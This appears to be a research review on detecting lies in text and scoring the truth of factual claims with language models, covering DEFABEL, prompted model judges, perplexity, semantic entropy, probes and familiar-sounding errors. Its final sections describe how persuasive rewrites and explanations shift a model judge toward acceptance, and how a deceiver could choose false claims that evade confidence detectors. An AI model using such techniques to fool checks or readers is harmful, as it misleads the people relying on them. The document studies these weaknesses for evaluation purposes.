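Velutharambath and colleagues built DEFABEL, a collection in which the same people wrote both the truths and the lies. In its later version, each participant saw five pairs of opposing statements, such as "Camels store fat in their hump" and "Camels store water in their hump". They chose the statement they believed most strongly, confirmed the choice and explained it. They then wrote one argument for that statement and one for its opposite, in random order. The argument against the participant's own belief counts as deceptive. The researchers offered a bonus for convincing writing and told participants that the texts would appear in a public forum.

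Asking participants about their beliefs before they argue improves on an earlier version of the study, in which they reported their beliefs only afterward. By then, some may have come to believe the position they had just defended.

The labels also depend on what the writer believes, not on whether the argument is true. Someone who thinks that camels' humps store water is labelled honest when arguing that they do, and deceptive when correctly arguing that they store fat. If nearly everyone knew the facts, the deceptive arguments would still mostly be the false ones, and a well-informed judge could identify them without detecting anything about the writer. Velutharambath and colleagues therefore surveyed people beforehand and kept the 30 topics on which beliefs varied most.

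The later version has 968 texts in German and 804 in English. After a correction for testing many features, no wording feature correlated significantly with deception in either language. Feature-based classifiers and fine-tuned language models both had macro F1 scores close to 0.5, which is about the score for random guessing on a balanced set. Macro F1 averages a score for truths and a score for lies. The same methods reached 0.7 to 0.8 on a collection of honest and dishonest opinions about issues such as abortion and euthanasia.

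Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that models succeed elsewhere by exploiting patterns specific to each dataset. Their measurements support this, because several cues go with honesty in some datasets and with deception in others. A LIWC score for how authentic a text sounds goes with honesty in two sets of opinions, but with deception in everyday statements and in accounts of people's plans. A more varied vocabulary, which theory associates with honesty, goes with deception in three of the four comparison datasets.

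The paper also raises another explanation. People writing honest opinions about abortion were not told to persuade anyone, whereas everyone in DEFABEL was trying to convince a reader. Honest and dishonest writers in DEFABEL may therefore have used the same techniques, which could erase any difference between sincere and insincere writing. If so, the cues in the opinion collections might be real signs of insincerity that persuasive writing hides. Separating the two explanations would require having the same people write about the same topics with and without an instruction to persuade, which none of these studies did.

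The study found no significant cues, but it could also have missed weak ones. With 804 texts and a correction for, say, a hundred features, a correlation has to reach about .12 to be significant. By this calculation, which is not in the paper, a cue as strong as amount of detail in Hartwig and Bond's data (−.20) would probably have been significant, but one as weak as plausibility (−.11) could easily have been missed. The classifiers' near-chance accuracy makes it less likely that many weak cues add up to something useful, although the classifiers had only a few hundred texts to learn from.

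The participants also may not really have been lying. They were completing an assignment, like students told to defend a position in a debate, and had nothing to lose if readers disbelieved them. Velutharambath and colleagues caution that lies with serious consequences could read differently. A person hiding a crime may feel a strain that someone writing about camels for a small bonus does not.

The DEFABEL result and the 74.4% average are compatible. The average describes classifiers that were usually trained on lies of the same type and from the same source as those in the test. Someone reading an unfamiliar author's argument has no such training set, and the author may rewrite the text until a classifier accepts it. DEFABEL more closely resembles factual claims in persuasive prose, so for those claims near-chance performance is a better starting assumption than 74%. There is more reason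 to think that wording helps with accounts of personal experience, but how much is unclear because so few studies use verified statements and new datasets.

### Prompted language models

A language model can also judge whether an author is lying without training on labelled lies, if someone gives it the text and asks. This is much closer to asking for a plausibility score than training a classifier is, and it lets the model use what it knows about people and the subject of the text.

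Early models judged almost every text truthful. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and a version of GPT-4 with three prompts. One asked neutrally whether the author was lying, another mentioned that the text might be deceptive, and the last said that half the texts were lies. The acceptance rates and accuracy below come from the summary of that study in *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025). The d′ and c values are this report's own calculations.

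| Prompt | Truths accepted | Lies accepted | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 99.8% | 99.0% | 51.4% | 0.5 | −2.6 |
| Mentions deception | 98.8% | 95.5% | 53.2% | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| Says half are lies | 78.0% | 55.3% | 61.3% | 0.6 | −0.5 |

Accuracy rose by ten percentage points when the models were told how common lies were, but d′ barely changed. The models could already separate truths from lies slightly under the neutral prompt, but calling almost every text honest hid this ability. When acceptance rates are this close to 100%, a few judgments can change d′ a lot, so the values in the first two rows are very approximate.

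Barkett and colleagues repeated the three prompts with eight newer models and 200 of the hotel reviews, which gave 4,800 judgments. They wanted to know whether reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, are less likely to label a review truthful. On average, the reasoning models in their three main pairs labeled 59% of reviews truthful, compared with 71% for the ordinary models from the same companies. But DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, labeled more reviews truthful than its ordinary counterpart, V3 (79% against 55%).

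The best result was 74.5%, from OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with the prompt that mentioned deception. GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model from the same company, got 55.0%, accepting 98% of genuine reviews and 88% of fake ones. Those rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.9, against 1.3 for o3. When the prompt said that half the reviews were fake, the order reversed, with GPT-4.1 at about 1.3 and o3 at 0.9. These d′ values are calculated here from the published rates, and with only 100 reviews of each kind, the differences could be due to chance. They give little reason to think that o3 was better at recognizing fake reviews, though it was clearly much readier to call a review fake.

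Barkett and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives a model a chance to reflect before defaulting to belief. Similarly, when Velutharambath and colleagues asked smaller models to reason step by step about the DEFABEL texts, the models went from calling most authors honest to calling most of them deceptive, but did not become much more accurate. Larger models again tended to call authors honest, whichever prompt was used. So reasoning can change how readily a model believes an author, but these studies do not show that it helps the model find liars.

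Barkett and colleagues also describe the trusting models as sycophantic, meaning too inclined to agree with the user. This goes beyond the evidence, because the user expressed no opinion about the reviews, and a lenient threshold would produce the same pattern. Their results also depend entirely on the hotel collection, so the models may have been distinguishing crowd workers from travelers. Some models may have seen the reviews during training, because they have been public since 2011. Barkett and colleagues consider that effect negligible but do not test it.

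### What the models treat as evidence

Velutharambath and colleagues asked models to explain their verdicts on DEFABEL. The prompt stated that an author could hold false beliefs and that intention mattered more than factual accuracy. Mistral-7B, a small open model, still justified many of its mistakes on the grounds that a deceptive text was factually accurate or that an honest one misrepresented the facts. It also cited an honest tone, coherence and expressions of emotion as reasons for classifying deceptive texts as honest.

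The model also used facts unreliably. The paper prints four arguments about what camels store in their humps, two for water and two for fat. One argument on each side was honest and the other deceptive. The model judged all four authors honest and described the information as accurate in explanations for both positions. It was apparently repeating each author's claim instead of checking it. A larger model would probably get the facts about camels right, but that would not show which authors believed what they wrote.

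Miah and colleagues found that models also rely on the cues people use. When Llama 3.1 judged hotel reviews, it often mentioned whether they contained specific details. In a sample of 86 such cases, it said 67 reviews lacked detail and called them all deceptive, but 13 were genuine. It called the other 19 truthful because they were specific, but 7 were fake. Detail was therefore a somewhat useful cue for these reviews. Vagueness misled the model on the statements about friends, where it called 16 vague speakers deceptive and was wrong about 11. People talking about friends are often vague even when they mean what they say.

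A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its verdict. The link between the cues it cites and its mistakes is still informative, because a deceptive author can easily add details and sound coherent. Asking for an explanation didn't make the models more accurate overall, and on courtroom testimony it made all three models that Miah and colleagues tested less accurate.

### Courtroom testimony

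In that study, GPT-4o judged 79.6% of the courtroom transcripts correctly after seeing labelled examples, compared with 74.5% of the hotel reviews and 55.7% of the statements about friends. This could mean that lies are easier to recognize when more is at stake, since real trials have serious consequences.

The collection has only 121 clips, so the 95% interval is wide, at roughly 72% to 87%. Its labels come from trial outcomes, with a guilty verdict indicating deception and a non-guilty verdict or exoneration indicating truthfulness. A model could therefore do well by predicting from the testimony who was likely to be convicted. That may be a sensible way to judge credibility, but it isn't evidence that lying changes how people speak. If a jury was wrong, a model that made the same mistake would be scored as correct.

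The labelled examples may also have given GPT-4o information about the case it was judging. It scored 71.7% with randomly chosen examples and 79.6% when the researchers chose examples that resembled the transcript in question. Some speakers appear in more than one clip, and the paper does not say whether the researchers kept each speaker's clips together when they separated examples from test items. If they didn't, a similar example could have come from the same person or trial.

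### Giving a model a theory of lying

Models might detect lies better if given research on deception. Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested this in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, using seven theories and 700 statements from five collections. Each prompt described one theory's main principles, and half the runs also included six passages retrieved from the most important works on that theory. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced 39,200 judgments in all.

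Accuracy was 54.5% with the retrieved passages and 54.6% without them, almost the same as the human average. The instructions described a theory in both conditions, so this comparison shows that the passages did not improve accuracy, but not whether having a theory did.

The choice of theory strongly affected how often the models labeled statements honest. They labeled 32.2% honest with the verifiability approach and 88.1% with truth-default theory, Levine's own account of why people normally believe one another. (Levine did not help build the theory-based systems or analyze the results.) Accuracy varied only from 50.9% to 58.8% across the seven theories. About 59.4% of the statements were honest, so labeling every statement honest would have been more accurate than using the models with any of the theories.

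Markowitz and Levine conclude that the theories gave models a rule for judging statements when they had little evidence, but didn't give them more information about the statements. Under the verifiability approach, for example, a statement with nothing to check looks like a lie, but many honest statements have nothing to check, particularly short ones or ones about feelings.

The gap between theories in their pooled results, which seems to contradict this conclusion, largely disappears when d′ is calculated separately for each collection. Across all the statements, d′ is about 0.50 for a theory that treats details and complications as signs of honesty and 0.07 for truth-default theory. The values below were calculated for this report from the published rates for the runs without retrieved passages, leaving out a second set of cheating interviews that contained only five lies. The leakage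 approach, from the psychologist Paul Ekman, looks for emotions that liars fail to hide.

| Statements | Truths / lies | Details and complications | Leakage approach | Truth-default theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 100 / 100 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Courtroom testimony | 60 / 61 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Opinions about friends | 100 / 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cheating interviews | 94 / 18 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

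Pooling the interviews with the reviews makes truth-default theory look worse. The interviews are mostly honest, and models using that theory accepted interview statements as true less often than reviews, which lowered the overall acceptance rate for truths more than the rate for lies.

The theory used within a collection matters much less than the kind of statement. The models do best by far on the hotel reviews, where all the lies come from crowd workers, and next best on testimony, where the labels depend on verdicts. They are close to chance on opinions about friends and on the cheating interviews, in which students denied having cheated at a trivia game. In these two sets, the same kind of speaker produced both the truths and the lies, and the labels did not depend on a jury's opinion. This pattern is evidence against a general ability to recognize lies from wording.

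### The same ability with the opposite leaning

Whether a model tends to classify people as honest or lying can depend on the material it is given. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025), Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people in 12 studies. It classified 71.7% of statements about friends as honest, but classified more than three-quarters of the people in the cheating interviews as liars. Giving the model a different persona, such as an FBI agent or an undergraduate, made no meaningful difference to its accuracy or its tendency to favor one answer.

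In one of these studies, the model recognized 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, according to Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone’s lying?*, a university account of the research. A headline about the first number would make the model sound like an excellent lie detector. In the terms used for people, however, it accepted 19.5% of truths (H) and 14.2% of lies (F):

d′ = z(0.195) − z(0.142) = −0.86 − (−1.07) ≈ 0.21

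c = −½[−0.86 + (−1.07)] ≈ +0.97

These figures are this report's own calculation. For people, d′ is about 0.20 and c is about −0.18. The model was therefore about as good as people usually are at telling truths from lies, but it leaned strongly toward disbelief, while people lean slightly toward belief. The comparison is approximate because the human figures come from many kinds of statements and the model had recordings rather than transcripts.

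This leaning greatly lowers the model's accuracy when lies are rare. If one statement in ten were a lie, the human rates would give 60% accuracy and the model's rates about 26%. Markowitz and Levine report an accuracy of only 15.9% for interviews with a realistic share of liars, where people score over 70%. Making the model more trusting would fix most of these errors, but would also make it believe even more of the statements about friends, which it already trusted too readily.

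## Where confidence scores come from and why familiar falsehoods score high

The wording of a factual claim gives little sign of whether it is false, so a useful plausibility score has to depend on the judge's knowledge. A language model stores its knowledge in billions of numerical weights, and nobody can simply look up a fact in them. It outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Researchers turn these probabilities, or the calculations behind them, into scores in five main ways, none of which measures truth directly.

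### Five ways to make a score

The simplest score is the average log-probability of the text. The model reads from left to right and gives each token xᵢ a probability that depends on the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, which shrinks as the text gets longer. To compare texts of different lengths, researchers average the logarithms over all n tokens. Perplexity expresses the same average as a measure of surprise:

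average log-probability = (1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability)

A text that a model predicts well has a perplexity close to 1. But one false word may hardly change the perplexity of a long passage. Suppose a model gives the false word "two" in "The Corinth Canal has two locks" a probability of 0.01, and gives every other token 0.9. The false word raises perplexity from 1.11 to 1.74 in a passage of ten tokens, but only to 1.22 in a passage of fifty.

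In *Lowest Span Confidence*, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested two alternatives to perplexity. One uses only the least likely token, which can wrongly flag a rare but correct name. The other uses the pair of neighboring words with the lowest average probability. When Llama-2-7B, a small open model, answered trivia questions, perplexity and both alternatives had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.83. On questions about a supplied passage, perplexity's AUROC fell below 0.5, while the least likely token reached about 0.76 and the word pair about 0.84.

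P(True) puts the question of truth to the model. The prompt contains a question and a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true. The score is the probability the model gives to the token "True":

P(True) = p("True" | question, proposed answer, request for a verdict)

This is closer to what a user wants to know, but it is still a next-token prediction, so anything in the prompt can affect it, including the tone of the proposed answer.

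Many commercial services do not reveal token probabilities, so their users can only ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The number it gives, such as "85%", is generated text like the rest of its reply. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 ways of detecting errors on 17 datasets and found that the usefulness of stated confidence varied strongly with the task and the model.

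A score near 0 can be as confident as a score near 1. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) converts p, the probability a judge gives that a claim is true, into the confidence of its verdict, c = max(p, 1 − p). A judge that gives a true claim a probability of 0.05 is wrong with a confidence of 0.95. Counting the errors with c of at least 0.9 shows how often a judge is confidently wrong, which an average calibration error can hide.

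The fourth score measures agreement among sampled answers. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. Another program groups the answers by meaning, for example by putting two together if each implies the other. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups. If a share pₖ of the answers falls into group k, the simplest version is:

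H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose ten answers split 5, 3 and 2 over three meanings:

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats

Ten answers with ten different meanings would give an entropy of 2.30 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). Ten identical answers give 0, whether the repeated answer is true (the Suez Canal has no locks) or false (the Corinth Canal has two locks).

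This method needs a question, so a user checking someone else's claim would first have to turn it into one, such as "How many locks does the Corinth Canal have?", and then see how many of the model's answers match the claim. This takes work, but unlike P(True), it never shows the model the author's wording, so confident prose can't influence the answers.

The last score comes from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes while it processes a text. Researchers record these numbers, h, for answers they know to be right or wrong. They then fit weights w and a constant b by logistic regression, as for the simple deception classifiers:

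P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Like those classifiers, a probe can learn differences unrelated to truth. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined a leading detector that had an AUROC of 0.73 on answers from Llama-2-7B. They compared it with a rule that ignored the answers' content and flagged every answer from one type of task, turning structured data into prose. The rule scored 0.71 because about 86% of the answers for that task contained errors, compared with about half for the other tasks. When they trained probes on this dataset and tested them on another, the probes performed close to chance.

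### What the scores detect when the wording is matched

Despite these weaknesses, the scores may still contain some knowledge. Researchers can test this by giving a model two texts that read equally well and differ only in what they claim.

*Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) compares pairs of sentences about simple events, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". Both sentences contain the same words, so neither length nor word frequency can explain a difference in their scores. The more plausible sentence had the higher total log-probability in 71% to 82% of such pairs, depending on the model. This rose to 91% to 97% in easier pairs, where the alternative was impossible ("The laptop bought the teacher") or unusual ("The actor won the battle").

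The same models did much worse when they were asked to judge plausibility than when their probabilities were compared. Falcon and MPT performed at chance with every prompt. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral chose the more plausible sentence 84% of the time when it saw both sentences in a role-reversal pair. When it had to label each sentence plausible or implausible, it got both right only 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. All three models have 7 billion parameters and are now old, so the gap between probabilities and answers may be much smaller in current models. These results are still a reason not to assume that different scores from one model measure the same thing.

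Kauf and colleagues were also studying what is typical rather than what is true. Text gives a distorted picture even of what is typical, because people write more about unusual events than about ordinary ones.

BrainBench comes closer to testing for truth. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, took abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and made a second version of each with a different result. An editor might swap the roles of two brain regions or change "decreases" to "increases", then adjust the rest of the abstract to keep it coherent. The background and methods stayed the same. For each of 200 pairs, the version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's answer.

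The models averaged 81.4%, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscience experts. Counting only answers from the top 20% of self-rated expertise on each item raised the human figure to 66.2%. In a test with two options, d′ is √2 × z(accuracy), which gives about 1.3 for the models and 0.5 for the experts. These values describe choices between two versions of the same abstract. Some subjects are harder to predict than others, so the results don't show that a single perplexity threshold would separate true abstracts from false ones on different subjects.

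Fluency is matched closely but not perfectly, since scientists wrote the original sentences and editors changed them. If clumsy edits had given the answers away, the models should have done nearly as well when shown only the sentences that differed, but they did much worse. They also did worse when the surrounding sentences came from other abstracts in the same subfield. Most of their advantage therefore seems to come from relating a study's result to its background and methods.

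Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorized the abstracts during training, and accuracy was no higher for abstracts published earlier in the year. A small model they trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, excluding the test items, also outperformed the experts. The models were right more often when their confidence, measured by the gap between the two perplexities, was higher.

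BrainBench is now mostly of historical interest, but later work helps explain its result. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also excelled at the test. People don't learn neuroscience by reading backward, so the models can't have needed anything like human reading. They apparently learned which results tend to go with which methods and brain regions. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* then combined the experts' confidence with the models' on 100 more pairs, for which GPT-4 had made the edits.

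Luo and colleagues suspected that step-by-step reasoning would not improve such predictions, because they depend on many weak signals rather than on deduction. Tests of frontier models from October 2026 suggest that it can, at least in machine learning. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) measures predictions by R², which is 0 for someone who always guesses the average result and 1 for perfect predictions. Going from the lowest to the highest reasoning level raised R² from 0.35 to 0.49 for Claude Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. It made little difference for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The gain was clearly above zero for GPT-6 Astra and nearly so for Opus 5.5.

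*TasteVal* (2026) has models predict the score an experiment will achieve. It compares their error with that of a naive forecast, which repeats the previous score, and with the error that no forecaster could avoid. Models have already closed half the gap between those two errors, and if the trend continues they will have closed 90% of it by October 2030. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reaches a less optimistic conclusion about forecasting in science generally.

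So model judgments can contain information about the world that goes well beyond how smoothly a text reads. But nobody chose the outcomes of these experiments to mislead a judge, and a false claim that people have reason to believe may fit what a model has learned better than the truth does.

### Errors that repeat

Agreement among a model's answers is a sign of truth only if its errors vary. To identify errors that don't vary, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, had each model give its most likely answer to a question and then 15 more with some randomness. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning.

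The table shows how well four scores separated correct answers from each kind of error, for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions. The values are AUROCs.

| Score | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | 0.91 | 0.73 |

Of the three scores that need no training, semantic entropy is the best when errors vary but the worst when they repeat. The poor result on repeated errors follows almost from the definition. A repeated error has an entropy of 0, so a correct answer can tie with it but never get a lower entropy. Ties count as half in the AUROC, so it can't exceed 0.5, and if 90% of the correct answers also have an entropy of 0, it is 0.45. The measured values across four models and two datasets range from 0.36 to 0.54. The few above 0.5 may mean that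 the detector drew new samples or grouped the answers slightly differently.

Larger models do not seem to solve the problem. Tan and colleagues compared open models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, errors that vary became much rarer, but repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, so they made up a growing share of the remaining errors. These models are all from 2024, and the trend may not have continued in the far more capable models that now exist.

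In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested persistence more strictly. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B each question in many equivalent wordings, with different instructions and amounts of randomness, and identified the questions that a model got wrong every time without ever expressing doubt. When the instructions asked only for an answer, these made up 36% of the questions the models got wrong. The share fell to 4% when one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", because the model then expressed uncertainty at least once on most of these questions.

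That result is encouraging, but the remaining errors were hard to catch. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed 50.4% of them on average, compared with 34.2% of persistent errors under the first set of instructions. The detectors differed greatly, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points. They gave their highest error scores to questions on which the model had already admitted doubt, where readers need the least help.

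A detector that flags only answers with confidence below 0.5 misses every error above 0.5. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) studied how common such errors are on questions that the models could answer correctly in other circumstances. In one setting, about 20% of a Mistral model's errors exceeded the threshold. Detectors that use only confidence can therefore perform well on average and still miss the errors that would mislead a reader most.

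Agreement across a model's samples can also make a correct answer look more secure than it is. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that the open model Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 samples (an entropy of 0). After the researchers added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. A judge that reads a persuasive text before answering could be misled in a similar way, even if it would have answered correctly without the text.

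### Errors built on real associations

A model may repeat some false answers because they draw on an association it has learned. Barack Obama lived and worked in Chicago for years, so his name and the city's often appear together. A model that wrongly completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is using that association. A model that gives Portland as an obscure person's birthplace may be relying only on the fact that Portland is a city.

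Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) use Obama to illustrate this distinction in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* In their experiments, they gave two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, 12,293 prompts about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, such as "The name of the father of [person] is".

To find out whether a wrong answer depended on the person's name, they interfered with the model's attention. Attention is the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The test has four steps:

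1. Record the probabilities, P, that the model gives to possible next tokens after the prompt.
2. Block the attention that carries information from the tokens of the person's name, and record the new probabilities, Q.
3. Measure how far the two sets of probabilities differ, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With M as the average of P and Q:

   JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

4. Compare the result with the average divergence for the model's correct answers. A wrong answer above that average counts as associated, and any other wrong answer as unassociated.

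The divergence is 0 if blocking the name changes nothing, which means the model would give the same kind of answer for anyone. A large divergence means the answer depended heavily on who the person was. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

The AUROCs below measure how well several scores separated each kind of error from correct answers on LLaMA-3-8B. Cheang and colleagues used monthly views of a person's Wikipedia page to measure how well known that person is.

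| Score | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| How well known the person is | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Probe on attention | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the name's activations | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on the last token's activations | 0.69 | 0.93 |

Mistral-7B gave similar results, with 0.46 to 0.63 for associated errors and 0.81 to 0.92 for unassociated ones. Agreement among five sampled answers did a little better than the answer's probability, but reached only about 0.62 for associated errors on both models, compared with 0.84 for unassociated ones.

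Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. When a model has learned nothing about a person, it spreads its probability over many names, and most confidence scores detect this. But if it answers wrongly because of an association it learned, it concentrates its probability on a few candidates, as it does when it answers correctly.

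An average over all errors hides this failure. The AUROC for a mixture of errors is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. About 16% of LLaMA-3-8B's errors were associated, so the answer's probability has an overall AUROC of roughly 0.16 × 0.49 + 0.84 × 0.86 = 0.80. The score looks useful overall, but it would do no better than chance against someone who used only associated errors.

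Associated errors are also more common in answers about well-known people, which readers are more likely to see. For the least-known people, 94% of the model's answers were unassociated errors and only 1% were associated errors. For the best-known, 52% were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. A test that asks mostly about obscure people will therefore make confidence scores look better than they are in ordinary use.

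The study is partly circular because it defines associated errors by a feature that correct answers also tend to have, so it is no surprise that a probe on attention has trouble telling the two apart. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a partly independent check, in which they disturbed the activations for the name and for the last token without blocking attention. Both mattered about as much for associated errors as for correct answers. The cutoff is also somewhat arbitrary, since many correct answers must fall below their own average. Neither objection changes the practical result that the usual scores do little to identify about one in six of this model's errors.

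The researchers also tried to teach LLaMA-3-8B to decline to answer. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new prompts of that kind, but also 29.5% of prompts it had previously answered correctly. After training on 1,000 associated errors, it refused only 33% of new prompts of that kind. The associated errors apparently had too little in common for the model to learn a general rule.

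Both models are small and date from 2024, and the study did not test stated confidence or models that reason before answering. Repeating it on a leading commercial model would require access to its activations, which companies rarely give outsiders.

### When names and facts go together by accident

While Cheang and colleagues sorted errors that models happened to make, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, built associations between surnames and personal attributes into the training data. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, a university, an employer and three other attributes, and trained small models on descriptions of half of them. With probability ρ, a person got the attribute assigned to their surname, much as surnames ending in "kov" suggest a Russian birthplace. Otherwise the attribute was random, so a higher ρ meant a stronger association.

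The detectors then had to separate answers about people in the training data from answers about strangers, whom the researchers had created by changing a known person's middle name. When surnames and attributes were uncorrelated (ρ = 0), some detectors did very well, because the training data did not favor any one answer for a stranger. When ρ was 0.9, most detectors failed, because the models confidently gave strangers the attribute that matched their surname. Models trained to answer "I don't know" about strangers also did so less often when the correlation was stronger, and increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help.

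Researchers cannot set ρ for a model that someone else has trained. Wang and colleagues therefore used Wikipedia to estimate how strongly the names in a question go with the names in a model's answer:

J = articles that mention both / articles that mention either

When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" is about eight times as strongly associated with the wrong answer (J = 0.0785) as with the right one (J = 0.0099).

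The researchers sorted answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, into five groups by J. They tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 only on stated confidence and on agreement among ten answers, because the companies' services did not expose the other measures. Both measures rose with J. On two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, they could also test perplexity, entropy, attention and probes. All of these scores got worse at separating right answers from wrong ones as J rose, and in the highest group most were barely better than guessing.

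This part of the study is observational, so questions with a high J may also be difficult for other reasons. Names that often appear together often do belong together, so greater confidence at a high J isn't a fault in itself. The stronger evidence is that the scores got worse at separating right answers from wrong ones within the groups. GPT-5 is the most capable model in these studies of familiar errors, and it is no longer at the frontier. The 2026 tests of frontier models described above measure how well the models predict experiments, so they provide little evidence of how the models score false claims that sound familiar.

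Wang and colleagues also use a simplified mathematical model to explain why confidence fails. Each case has a label of +1 or −1. In one region of the data, 99% of cases follow a pattern, so when the pattern gives +1, the best prediction is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98. Elsewhere the labels are random, and the best prediction is 0. The model's confidence is the absolute value of its prediction. They prove, under technical assumptions, that certain models that fit all their training data and still generalize well will have a confidence close to 0.98 on new cases in the first region. A detector that flags predictions with a confidence below, say, 0.9 will therefore flag none of these cases, including the 1% that break the pattern.

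That confidence is reasonable for a case picked at random, because following the pattern gives the right answer 99% of the time, but it is misplaced for the exceptions. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.99 to each of 1,000 claims that follow a pattern, and 990 of them are true. The scores are perfectly calibrated. If someone then publishes only the ten false claims, each still has a score of 0.99. Someone who wants to deceive can look for false claims like these, which fit everything a reader or a model would expect.

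A second model may help, because different models often make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B repeated Qwen2.5-14B's error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. They had a second model read the first one's answers, trained a probe on the second model's activations and combined it with the first model's probe. With probes trained on trivia, this raised the AUROC for detecting Llama-3.1-8B's repeated errors on science questions from 0.73 to 0.83. A model judging text by another author is already in the second model's position. But the 9.6% covers repeated errors of every kind, and models trained on much the same text may share more of the errors that come from common associations.

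## How explanations and style change a model's verdict

A reason attached to a claim can give a judge something to check, which should raise d′. It can also just make the claim easier to accept, which would move only the criterion. Researchers can find out which happens by showing a judge the same claim with and without a reason.

Cai and colleagues tested whether an explanation changes a model's verdict on an answer, using questions about images and 14 models that accept both images and text. One question asks which country on a chart of GDP per capita ended with the second-lowest value. The model gets the chart, the question and a proposed answer, Ethiopia, and picks one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". In other runs it also gets an explanation of 80 to 100 words, for example that Pakistan's line ends lowest and Ethiopia's ends just above it.

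OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers (96 wrong and 84 right) and the explanations supporting them. Some explanations were plain justifications written after the answer. Others were reasoning traces, the steps the model wrote down while working out the answer. The model also rewrote the traces using 41 persuasion techniques, such as compliments and threats. Two other kinds of explanation gave no support and were included for comparison. Empty explanations consisted of generic phrases that would suit any image, and mismatched ones were reasoning traces for a different question in the same field.

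| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive rewrite | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Empty | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

Plain justifications cut the rejection of wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, reasoning traces by 13.8, and deliberate persuasion by 12.5. The judges also rejected fewer right answers, by almost as much, so the criterion moved clearly toward acceptance while d′ hardly changed on average. The change in d′ is quite uncertain, though. For plain justifications, its 95% interval runs from −0.16 to +0.26, which is wide compared with the starting d′ of only about 0.5 implied by the average rejection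 rates.

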